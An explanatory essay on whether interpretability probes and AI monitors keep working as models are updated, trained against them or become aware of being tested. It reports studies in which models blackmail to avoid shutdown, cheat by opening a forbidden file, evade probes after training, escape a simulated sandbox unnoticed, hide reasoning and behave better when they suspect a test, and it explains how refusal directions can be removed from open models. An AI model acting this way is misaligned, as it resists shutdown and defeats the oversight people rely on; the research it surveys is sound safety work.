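Developers usually make a new release by fine-tuning, or further training, a base model that has already learned from enormous amounts of text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws, with those of the base versions. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the running total that the model passes from layer to layer.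 They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in the original training.

Their tests of "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, support the same conclusion. Most methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If training usually changes a model's behavior more than its internal representations, a signal in one version of the model should generally still exist in the next.

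An old probe may fail even when a neuron keeps its function, because the neuron can come to respond more strongly or to more inputs.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, directly tested old probes on newer models. He trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, using prompts that put the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's own chat version of the model and to a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by distillation, training the base on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

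He measured success by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The probes' AUC was 0.878 to 0.931 on their original models, and it changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. The change was this small even though the extra training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. A probe's score depends only on movement along its own direction, so some of the rotation probably didn't affect it.

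The near-zero changes slightly understate how outdated the probes were, because the successors were easier to probe than the base models. When Tsatsos trained a new probe on each successor, it beat the old one by 0.006 to 0.033.

Other tests found larger losses. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-3B to refuse requests, and ordinary probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUC. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused no comparable drop. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) also reports that quantization left most old probes intact, while fine-tuning a small set of weights often made them stale, though the effect varied greatly between probes. The signal was usually still present, but the old probe was no longer aligned with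 it.

The size of an update seems to be a poor predictor of how much it damages probes. DeepSeek's distillation was a much larger update than a small amount of refusal training, yet it damaged the probes less, possibly because refusal training acts on the part of the model that many safety probes read. The stage of training may matter too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports a test of old probes across three stages of training in two models. Most of the gap between old and fresh probes appeared in the first stage, when the models learned from example answers, rather than during the later preference training and reinforcement learning.

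A fall of 0.08 in AUC sounds minor, but it can halve a detection rate. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.95 gives a distance of 2.33. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms also lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless prompt, so the detector catches exactly half the harmful ones. If AUC falls to 0.87, the distance shrinks to 1.59 and the detector catches only 23%.

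### Thresholds that no longer fit

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high while the alarm threshold stops working. Tsatsos found this on a second set of prompts. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless. On the distilled successors, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUC on this set hardly fell and in two cases rose. The probes also missed more on new prompts. Thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in the first set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in the second.

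Detectors don't always age this way. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reports that the false-alarm rate at the old threshold stayed within a factor of two between Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version. On a busy service, though, even a doubling would mean flagging many more innocent users.

A company can easily reset a threshold, since it needs only harmless prompts from current traffic to restore the false-alarm rate. Realigning a probe whose direction has drifted takes more work, but it may not need labeled examples either. Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference prompts. If an update rotates all activations together, these angles stay the same. Their probes lost less performance after updates than ordinary ones did. Even on different models, they kept on average at least 85%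 of the amount by which their AUC exceeded 0.5, the level of chance.

### Probes for what a model will do

Most of these tests concern properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, but many interpretability findings concern the model's own conduct. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) found that probes for conduct transfer less well between models. They moved probes among six models from four families, using 600 ordinary sentences to work out how one model's activations correspond to another's. Simple probes for properties of the prompt kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUC.

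They also tested probes for sycophancy, meaning whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of one common type fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the old and new models changed their answers on different prompts. Agreement between the models was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a probe that correctly predicted the old model's behavior would often have been wrong about the new one. Repairing such a probe may require examples of the new model misbehaving, which are harder to collect than harmful prompts.

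Simpler probes, which used only the difference between two averages, as Goodfire's does, lasted longer. On sycophancy, they fell from 0.78 to 0.71, starting lower than the more closely fitted probes but finishing higher. According to Alpman and Altun, the fitted probes declined more because they relied on directions in which the original model's activations vary little, and these directions correspond poorly to anything in the next model. A researcher who publishes whichever probe scores best on today's model may therefore be choosing one that will work poorly on later models.

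### How large the baseline is

The table converts the results from two of these studies into a common measure, the share of above-chance AUC that a probe lost.

| What changed | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Successor of the same base model, same prompts (Tsatsos) | from a 3% loss to a 7% gain |
| Same model, different set of prompts (Tsatsos) | 21% to 59% |
| Different model family, property of the prompt (Alpman and Altun) | 0.5% to 6% |
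| Different model family, sycophancy (Alpman and Altun) | 25% for simple probes, about 60% for fitted ones |

Probes that concerned the prompt lost far more performance with new prompts than with new models. Part of that loss reflects a harder test, because a classifier given only the words of the prompts lost 39% on the same change. Neither study's changes were chosen to represent a typical year of use, so the ranges can't yield an annual rate. But they suggest it would be normal for a published detector to lose a fifth of its above-chance AUC while its users were making new kinds of requests. If the requests had stayed similar and the model had been only lightly updated, the same loss would be a reason to suspect that somebody had reacted to the detector.

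None of these studies followed one detector, at one threshold, through months of real use. Most tests on updated models used small open-weight models, and the successors usually shared a base with the original. A leading company's next model may have a new base, and the closest available evidence for that case is the comparison between model families. There is the least evidence on how well probes for deception or cheating work after updates, although these are the probes a laboratory would most want to keep working.

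A company could measure its own baseline if it kept the old model and the old test prompts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a probe catches 90% of attacks with the old prompts and the old model, 80% with new prompts and the old model, 85% with the old prompts and the new model, and 70% with new prompts and the new model. Changing only the prompts lowers the catch rate by 10 points, and changing only the model lowers it by 5. Changing both lowers it by 20, which is 5 more than the two separate drops added together. The new attacks would have to come from testers who had never seen the detector or the paper about it, and who received the same instructions each time.

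The company would then need the detection rate for real misuse, including the cases the probe missed. To measure it, people would have to review a random sample of traffic, which is expensive when misuse is rare. If the probe caught only 55% of real misuse, and the testers' attacks resembled what misusers would have sent had they not reacted to the probe, the 15-point drop from the 70% baseline would be due to their reaction.

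## What happens when developers train models on internal signals

A developer who reads about a detector for cheating can do more than install it. The developer can also use it in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Subtracting the detector's reading gives

reward = task score − λ × detector score

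where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating always earns a task score of 1, while honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and so earn 0.6 on average. If λ is 0.8 and cheating gets a detector score of 0.9, cheating is worth only 0.28, and honest work, with a detector score of zero, pays better. But another way of cheating might have a detector score of just 0.2. It would be worth 0.84, so training would favor it if the model ever tried it. The alarms become rare in either case.

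Experiments have produced this second outcome, in which the signal falls while the behavior continues. Goodhart's law applies to developers as it does to misusers, but training can change the activations themselves, and for every user at once. This damage adds to any accuracy the detector loses through new inputs and routine updates. Training on a detector can also succeed, and publication then spreads the benefit.

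### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. To avoid paying to fact-check every claim during training, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of claims by searching the web, then trained probes to predict its verdicts from the activations of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model. They estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini.

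The method has four steps:

1. The model writes a long factual answer. One probe locates the claims that somebody could check, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. For each doubtful claim, the model starts a separate conversation in which it chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a reply.
3. Two other probes score the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, whose parameters stay fixed throughout training.
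4. The training program multiplies the score by ratings of how readable and relevant the reply is, and makes replies with high totals more likely.

The frozen copy is the main safeguard. The trained model's own activations never enter the score, so training can raise the score only by changing what the model writes.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes 90, even with the probes switched off. Inserting retractions and corrections while the model is still writing an answer makes the rest of the answer more accurate, which lowers the number to 55. The retractions and corrections themselves resolve a net 13 more, leaving 42. To get this result, the model wrote 32 replies to each doubtful claim, and the reward probes helped choose among them.

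Only the 10-point part is clearly due to the training. The 35-point part depends on running probes while the model writes. Without any training, the original model achieved a total reduction of about 31% when it used the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. A developer who followed this method would therefore still need working probes after training.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked by using them to choose among replies twice, once with the frozen model's activations and once with the trained model's. The chosen replies fixed or retracted essentially the same share of false claims both times, so training had apparently not disrupted how these probes rank replies. But this was a single training run, and a probe's ranking can hold up even when its alarm threshold no longer fits the model, as Tsatsos found with updated models.

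The monitoring probes also remained useful. On the trained model, with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. These figures can't show how much the probes had declined, because the test before training used a different measure and was run on claims that Gemini had already located. Training never rewarded the model for lowering these probes' scores, so the fact that they still worked is weaker evidence than the same result for the reward probes.

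With the probes off, the model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, as it had before, so it didn't cut its errors by saying less. Its results on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on one test of general knowledge. Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so any consistent mistake by Gemini could have passed unnoticed, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. They say more training might eventually teach the model to evade the probes.

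### Training on a published finding about behavior

The closest measured case of training on a published safety finding involves behavior rather than activations. In 2025, Anthropic described tests in which AI models from several companies, placed in fictional workplaces, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train its Claude models not to do this. Most of the experiments used models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the tests, so their initial training data could not have included accounts of the tests.

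The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the AI declined to act unethically, then tried other data. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

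| Training data | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar transcripts with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| More transcripts of that kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last two models looked equally good in these tests but differed in situations they had not trained on. Training on near copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in Anthropic's broader automated audits. The advice data, in which a user faces the difficult decision and the AI only advises, gave the best overall result on one such audit. The quality of the answers mattered as well as the topic. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles, the model misbehaved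 in 19% of tests.

Released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on near copies of a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Although the finding lost value as an independent test, it still helped the researchers diagnose the problem. They concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools, which helped them design training that worked in a wider range of situations.

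Anthropic discovered the problem itself and could have trained on it in private, so publication didn't cause its response. Publication does allow other developers to train on the same problem and report a reassuring score. The case is only a rough guide to what would happen with a published probe, because a blackmail scenario tests one situation, whereas a good probe for deception would work in many. Training against the probe might therefore change behavior more widely. It might also do more damage, because a probe the model had learned to evade could fail in all those situations.

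### The case for keeping a test out of training

Many AI safety researchers call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", after the title of a March 2025 essay by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opens with the objection that optimizing against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

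The argument rests on the need for a held-out detector, one that isn't used in training. A developer who trains a model to behave well can check the result by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. If the developer trains on that text too, they can still check the model's activations. If they also train on the activations, they have no deeper signal left to check.

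As an invented example, suppose a model cheats in 20% of attempts, and a held-out probe catches 80% of the cheating with no false alarms, so it flags 16% of attempts. The developer then trains the model against a different probe until that probe flags almost nothing. If the held-out probe still flags 16% of attempts, the model is probably cheating as much as before. If it flags 1%, the model has probably become more honest, unless the two probes depend on the same signal and training has disabled both.

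Publication makes independence harder to guarantee, because an outside auditor who uses a published probe has to trust that the developer didn't train against it or against another probe that measures much the same signal. Keeping the probe secret avoids this problem but prevents other researchers from checking how well it works.

A held-out detector can also lose value without being used in training. Suppose a developer can't fix a model's dishonesty and keeps training new versions until one passes an audit. If the audit misses one dishonest model in ten, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five dishonest versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Anyone relying on the audit, including the developer, needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

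### Nanda's case for doing the research

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks this argument justifies caution in training the most advanced models but not a taboo on research. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) points out that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for good behavior. Developers might be able to use activations to specify goals that are difficult to specify from outside the model, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching.

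He also doubts that interpretability provides a dependable test yet. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considers companies' use of interpretability in their safety reports experimental. If the tools are poor tests, a ban on training with them would protect little.

In his view, a probe only needs to be harder to evade than the desired behavior is to learn, because training tends to find the easiest way to raise the reward. In the invented example with λ, the penalty works if the model learns to do the task honestly before it learns the kind of cheating that gets a low detector score.

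#### Rewards and direct gradients

Nanda distinguishes two ways to use a probe's score in training. In the reward method, the model produces several answers, the probe scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. With direct gradients, the training program calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the score, then changes the parameters to lower it. He is less worried about the reward method, though he thinks it could still break a probe. One commenter predicted the opposite, reasoning that direct gradients would disable only the probe in use, while rewards would teach the model to avoid probes in general.

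*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, compared the two methods. The researchers gave a model with nine billion parameters an arithmetic game in which it had to reach a target number, and told it not to open a file that contained the target. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten rounds of training. When the researchers penalized a probe's score, by either method, the model almost stopped opening the file and eventually solved 96% to 98% of the games honestly. They counted how often the model opened the file, so this improvement doesn't depend on a detector being accurate.

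They then tested the original probe by its balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on forbidden and permitted actions. Guessing gets 0.5.

| How the probe entered training | Original probe before | Original probe after | New probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Direct gradients | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 to 0.98 |

Direct gradients made the original probe nearly useless even though the model had stopped cheating, so a detector's failure doesn't prove that the bad behavior continues. The probe stayed much more accurate under the reward method, but its average error still rose from 2% to between 10% and 13%. Some of this increase may come from the 150 rounds of training themselves rather than the penalty.

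A second experiment, on harmful answers from two small models, gave similar results. Direct gradients reduced the original probe's AUC from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 rounds. When the researchers used the same probe only to set rewards, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. New probes worked after either method, which is evidence against the commenter's prediction at this scale.

Preserving a probe doesn't guarantee sensible behavior, however. In the same experiment, training with a reward from a frozen copy of the model protected the probe and cut a measure of harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the trained models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With much more training, their answers became long moral lectures or repeated refusals, which scored well but were unhelpful.

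#### Frozen and refreshed probes

A developer can keep the same probe throughout training or refit it as the model changes. Nanda worries more about refitting, for example every 100 steps. Training against each new probe would put pressure on whatever signal remained, and might eventually produce a model that no probe could read. If the developer kept the same probe, he would expect a newly fitted one to work after training. He concedes that refitting would probably make the training more effective.

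*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the second half of that trade-off in experiments that used direct gradients. When the probes were frozen, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Continuously updating the probes substantially reduced that compliance. Updated probes for dishonesty also raised another model's score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a test of honesty under pressure, without making the model less capable.

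Frozen probes failed in the harmfulness experiment, but every method improved behavior in the arithmetic game. Nanda's point about the easiest path probably explains the difference. The game rewarded honest solutions, so the model had something good to learn instead of cheating. In the harmfulness experiment, the probe provided the only signal about how to answer harmful requests, and it didn't indicate what a good answer would look like. Even the successful models rarely refused openly. They often produced garbled text or reinterpreted the request as something harmless, such as a question about cooking.

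The results do not support Nanda's fear about refreshing, at least over short runs. Libon and colleagues fitted new probes after training and obtained an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99 after training and 0.99 before. They conclude that their results weigh against a categorical ban. However, Fel and colleagues found that in one very small artificial network, refreshing an intervention often enough defeated simple probes, although a more flexible probe still worked.

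The success of a new probe is also limited evidence that an auditor could catch a dishonest model. Libon and colleagues tested theirs on texts from an existing labeled collection. Their results show that a trained model's activations still distinguish honest texts from dishonest ones, but an auditor needs to know whether the activations reveal the model's own dishonesty, including kinds for which nobody has labeled examples. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) summarizes a less encouraging result by Taufeeque and colleagues. After reinforcement learning on programming tasks, new probes trained on the same sort of task still separated cheating from honest code, but new probes for deception in general, which an auditor would want for detecting misconduct that nobody anticipated, did much worse.

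### Goodfire's limits and the critics' replies

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, agrees with critics that simple training against a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. It argues that modest changes, such as scoring with a frozen copy, have prevented this in the company's experiments. It also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they must take little compute, but the examination before a model's release can be slow and thorough. That examination might use a second AI to answer questions about the model's activations.

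The proposal would work only if the two kinds of tool fail independently. Goodfire acknowledges that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how different the tools can be. A developer could test this by training a model against one tool and measuring how much the others deteriorate. Goodfire calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a frontier model.

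Another idea in the essay is to break each training update into parts that a person can name, then apply only the desirable ones. For example, a model could learn mathematics from a text without also learning to imitate its style. One participant in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* replied that this would help only if researchers could identify every part correctly, because otherwise the training pressure would shift to the parts they don't understand. Another defended the general approach by comparing it to human compassion. People seem to feel rewarded or distressed by their beliefs about a distant friend, which are internal states, yet compassion generally lasts through life. The comparison suggests that a stable design may exist, but it doesn't show how to build one for a language model.

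Critics also distrust the commercial incentives. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, another LessWrong discussion, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, wrote that he would endorse using such techniques in a frontier training run only with a strong solution for separating training from testing. His critic welcomed this and agreed that research on the size of the effects would be valuable, but doubted that a company with a product to sell was best placed to do it. McGrath would not promise to refuse leading AI companies as customers, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, or a training technique that had passed demanding tests.

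The two sides also disagree about how soon this could happen. Nanda expects that frontier companies won't adopt the technique in the near future unless it brings large gains, because their training systems are complicated and hard to change. One commenter replied that the necessary changes would take a few days. If the commenter is right, a developer could start training on a useful probe soon after it is published.

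Another critic objected that companies tend to use any helpful method until somebody proves that it hides misbehavior, and said they should have to show beforehand that it doesn't. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily produce such a proof. He added that the researchers would also have to show that the training had broken a tool worth keeping, and that so far people had shown model internals to be useful for only one important job, detecting misuse.

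## What deployed models show so far

Companies now use internal detectors for more than catching misuse, so some evidence comes from models in public use. Much of it consists of case reports, in which a company describes its own system or a single incident. Other evidence comes from measurements that compare how often something happens under stated conditions. A case report can show that a developer, an outsider or a model reacted in a certain way once. Estimating how much value a published finding has lost requires a measurement and a comparison that separates the effect of publication from the effects of other changes.

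### Probes in daily use

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) is a case report on how the company monitors its internal traffic for misconduct by AI agents. Activation probes form the first layer. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a post on LessWrong, they run on the model's activations at every token it generates and flag worrying cases. A language model then reviews these cases, followed by an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People handle the response.

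Probes use little enough compute to check every conversation, while an agent that investigated each one would use far too much. But if the reviewer sees only what the probes flag, it can't catch what they miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probes flag 80% of misconduct and the reviewer recognizes 90% of the cases it receives. Together they catch 72%. If the probes' rate fell to 40%, the total would fall to 36%, even if the reviewer's rate stayed the same. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. An audit would reveal this kind of decline only if it included traffic that the probes had not flagged.

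OpenAI lists monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a separate goal. Keeping the monitor's score out of the reward removes the most obvious incentive, but an indirect one is harder to avoid. If engineers respond to flagged transcripts by changing the training data, and keep whichever change produces the fewest alarms, they are selecting for models that don't set off the monitor, even though the reward never penalizes a model for setting it off.

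Anthropic has combined probes with larger classifiers to block misuse, in a design it published in January 2026 as Constitutional Classifiers++. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* explains that a language model that screens conversations can double the cost of a service if it is about as capable as the model it monitors. Adding a probe reduced the cost and the error rate. If, for illustration, the probe cleared 95% of traffic and the classifier read only the rest, screening would add about 5% to the cost instead of 100%. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar benefit in tests on Gemini. A developer that keeps using a published design evidently still finds it worthwhile, but this is weak evidence that the design works as well as before, because the developer may have nothing better.

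Developers are also coming to depend more on activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months over a complete account of how models work. One reason is that monitoring a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at such unwritten thinking than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

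Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. If readers of a paper learned to evade one of these monitors, Anthropic would therefore lose one of several safeguards. The loss would matter more if models' written reasoning became less informative and the company had to rely on activations instead.

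### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool from Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations from one token and writes a short explanation. The second reconstructs the activations from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared difference between the original and reconstructed activations small.

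The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the explanations are no better than guessing the average activations every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The tested versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Explanations can score well without being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle invent a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the plain meaning of the text.

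The explanations contain many false statements. The researchers could identify the false ones when they were about the text the model was reading. Statements about the text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can't check statements about the model's beliefs in the same way, which is a good reason not to let such a tool block a user's request by itself.

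The tool has nevertheless helped Anthropic find the cause of a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it began to answer. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

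This is only a case report, but it shows a good way for a developer to respond to an internal signal. Correcting the data removes a cause of the behavior without rewarding the model for a lower reading. The developer can then use the same tool to check whether the correction worked.

### Open models and closed ones

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in open chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. Disclosing this direction is more serious than disclosing a working probe, which only detects harmful requests, because the direction is part of how the model refuses them. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can therefore use it to attack the safeguard itself.

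People share versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed, but the number of such versions is a poor measure of the paper's effect. Somebody may upload one altered model in a dozen file formats and sizes, each with its own entry. The total number of open-weight models has also grown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of the 1,000 chat models uploaded in a month before the paper had their refusals removed, and that 200 of 4,000 did in a month a year later. The count would have risen fivefold, but the share only from 4% to 5%.

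Linking the count to the paper would take further evidence. Uploaders often describe how they altered a model, so a researcher could count the models whose descriptions mention this finding separately from those altered by other methods. But people were already removing refusals by ordinary fine-tuning before 2024. Some of them would have switched to the new method for convenience, and their models would have existed without the paper. The paper's effect on supply includes only the models that nobody would otherwise have made, and its effect on misuse depends on what people did with them.

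Outsiders can do much less with the same finding on a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because they can't access its activations or parameters. At best, they could look for a disguise that works on an open model and try it on the closed one through the company's service. The company could see those attempts, close the accounts and change its classifiers. One paper could therefore disable a safeguard in open models but have almost no effect on closed ones, so an average across the two would be misleading.

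### Models that suspect a test

The model itself is the third party that could react. Researchers already have evidence that models can represent internally, or state in their output, that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it identifies a likely test could pass every safety evaluation and still misbehave in ordinary use.

Neel Nanda presented an influential example from Anthropic in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in tests for misaligned behavior, but it often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that the model scored well partly because it was aware of being tested. The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because altering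 a model's activations can disturb its behavior in other ways.

OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this evaluation awareness as a limit on fixed sets of tests, which is one reason to also monitor models during training and use.

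In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't mean concluding that it is true, and the figure means little without the rate in ordinary use. If the model also wondered about tests during 90% of its ordinary work, suspicion would hardly help it tell evaluations from ordinary use, but if it did so during only 2%, it could behave quite differently in each.

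AISI also measured how well monitors work when they read what a model does or writes. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports several of the results:

- GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
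- In a simulated sandbox (a restricted environment) with weak protection, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

The last result excludes runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so successful, undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off and showed the monitor only the model's actions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

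*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the full report on this work, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The results compare successive models, so they can't separate the effect of greater ability from that of anything the models may have learned about monitors. The mathematics result looks like greater ability, because a model could solve a problem without writing the steps even if it had never read about monitoring. None of the three results tests a probe, which might still be able to read what a model computes when it reasons without writing.

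### Suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6 did not voice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for suspicion that a model doesn't express. In one case report, Opus 4.6 blackmails no one in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. But the explanation of its activations includes the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

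They then measured how common this was. For each transcript, they picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and generated an explanation for each. A separate model judged whether any of the explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

In ordinary use of Claude for programming inside Anthropic, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion, so a monitor that reads only the model's words would have flagged none of those transcripts.

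The 5% line is a weak one, however. Two flags in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use at all. The rule for flagging a transcript also magnifies small differences. If each explanation has a chance p of mentioning a test, and the chances are independent, the share of transcripts flagged is

1 − (1 − p)^50

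This is about 5% when p is 0.1% and about 39% when p is 1%. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

Another weakness appeared in the blackmail evaluation, where the model stated suspicion of a test more often than the autoencoder detected it. A sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss one short remark in a long answer, but even the explanations for tokens right next to such a remark didn't mention a test. The tool therefore misses some stated suspicion, and it may also miss unstated suspicion, which nobody can check.

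To check whether the readings track what the model believes, the researchers shifted its activations to make it more or less likely to suspect a test. Shifting them toward "this is a test" raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and shifting them the other way lowered the readings. This check is fairly easy to pass, because the researchers added the direction to the activations that the autoencoder reads, so an autoencoder that merely described the added direction would also have passed.

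A second experiment changed only the prompts. Claude rewrote questions from 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from somebody who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The tool's readings stayed the same or fell for all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is better evidence that the tool detects suspicion, because the researchers did not alter the activations.

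### Where the suspicion comes from

A model may recognize a test because it has read published research about it, because its developer trained it on similar scenarios, or because the situation looks artificial. In each case, the model could voice the same suspicion and have much the same activations, so detecting evaluation awareness doesn't identify its cause.

When a model knows a test by name, it seems most likely to have read about it. Some of the explanations on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, named the benchmark, so Opus 4.6 must have met the name in training. But the model that writes the explanations is a copy of Opus 4.6 and knows the same names. It might read "programming test" in the activations and add the most famous example. The researchers found this kind of detail unreliable.

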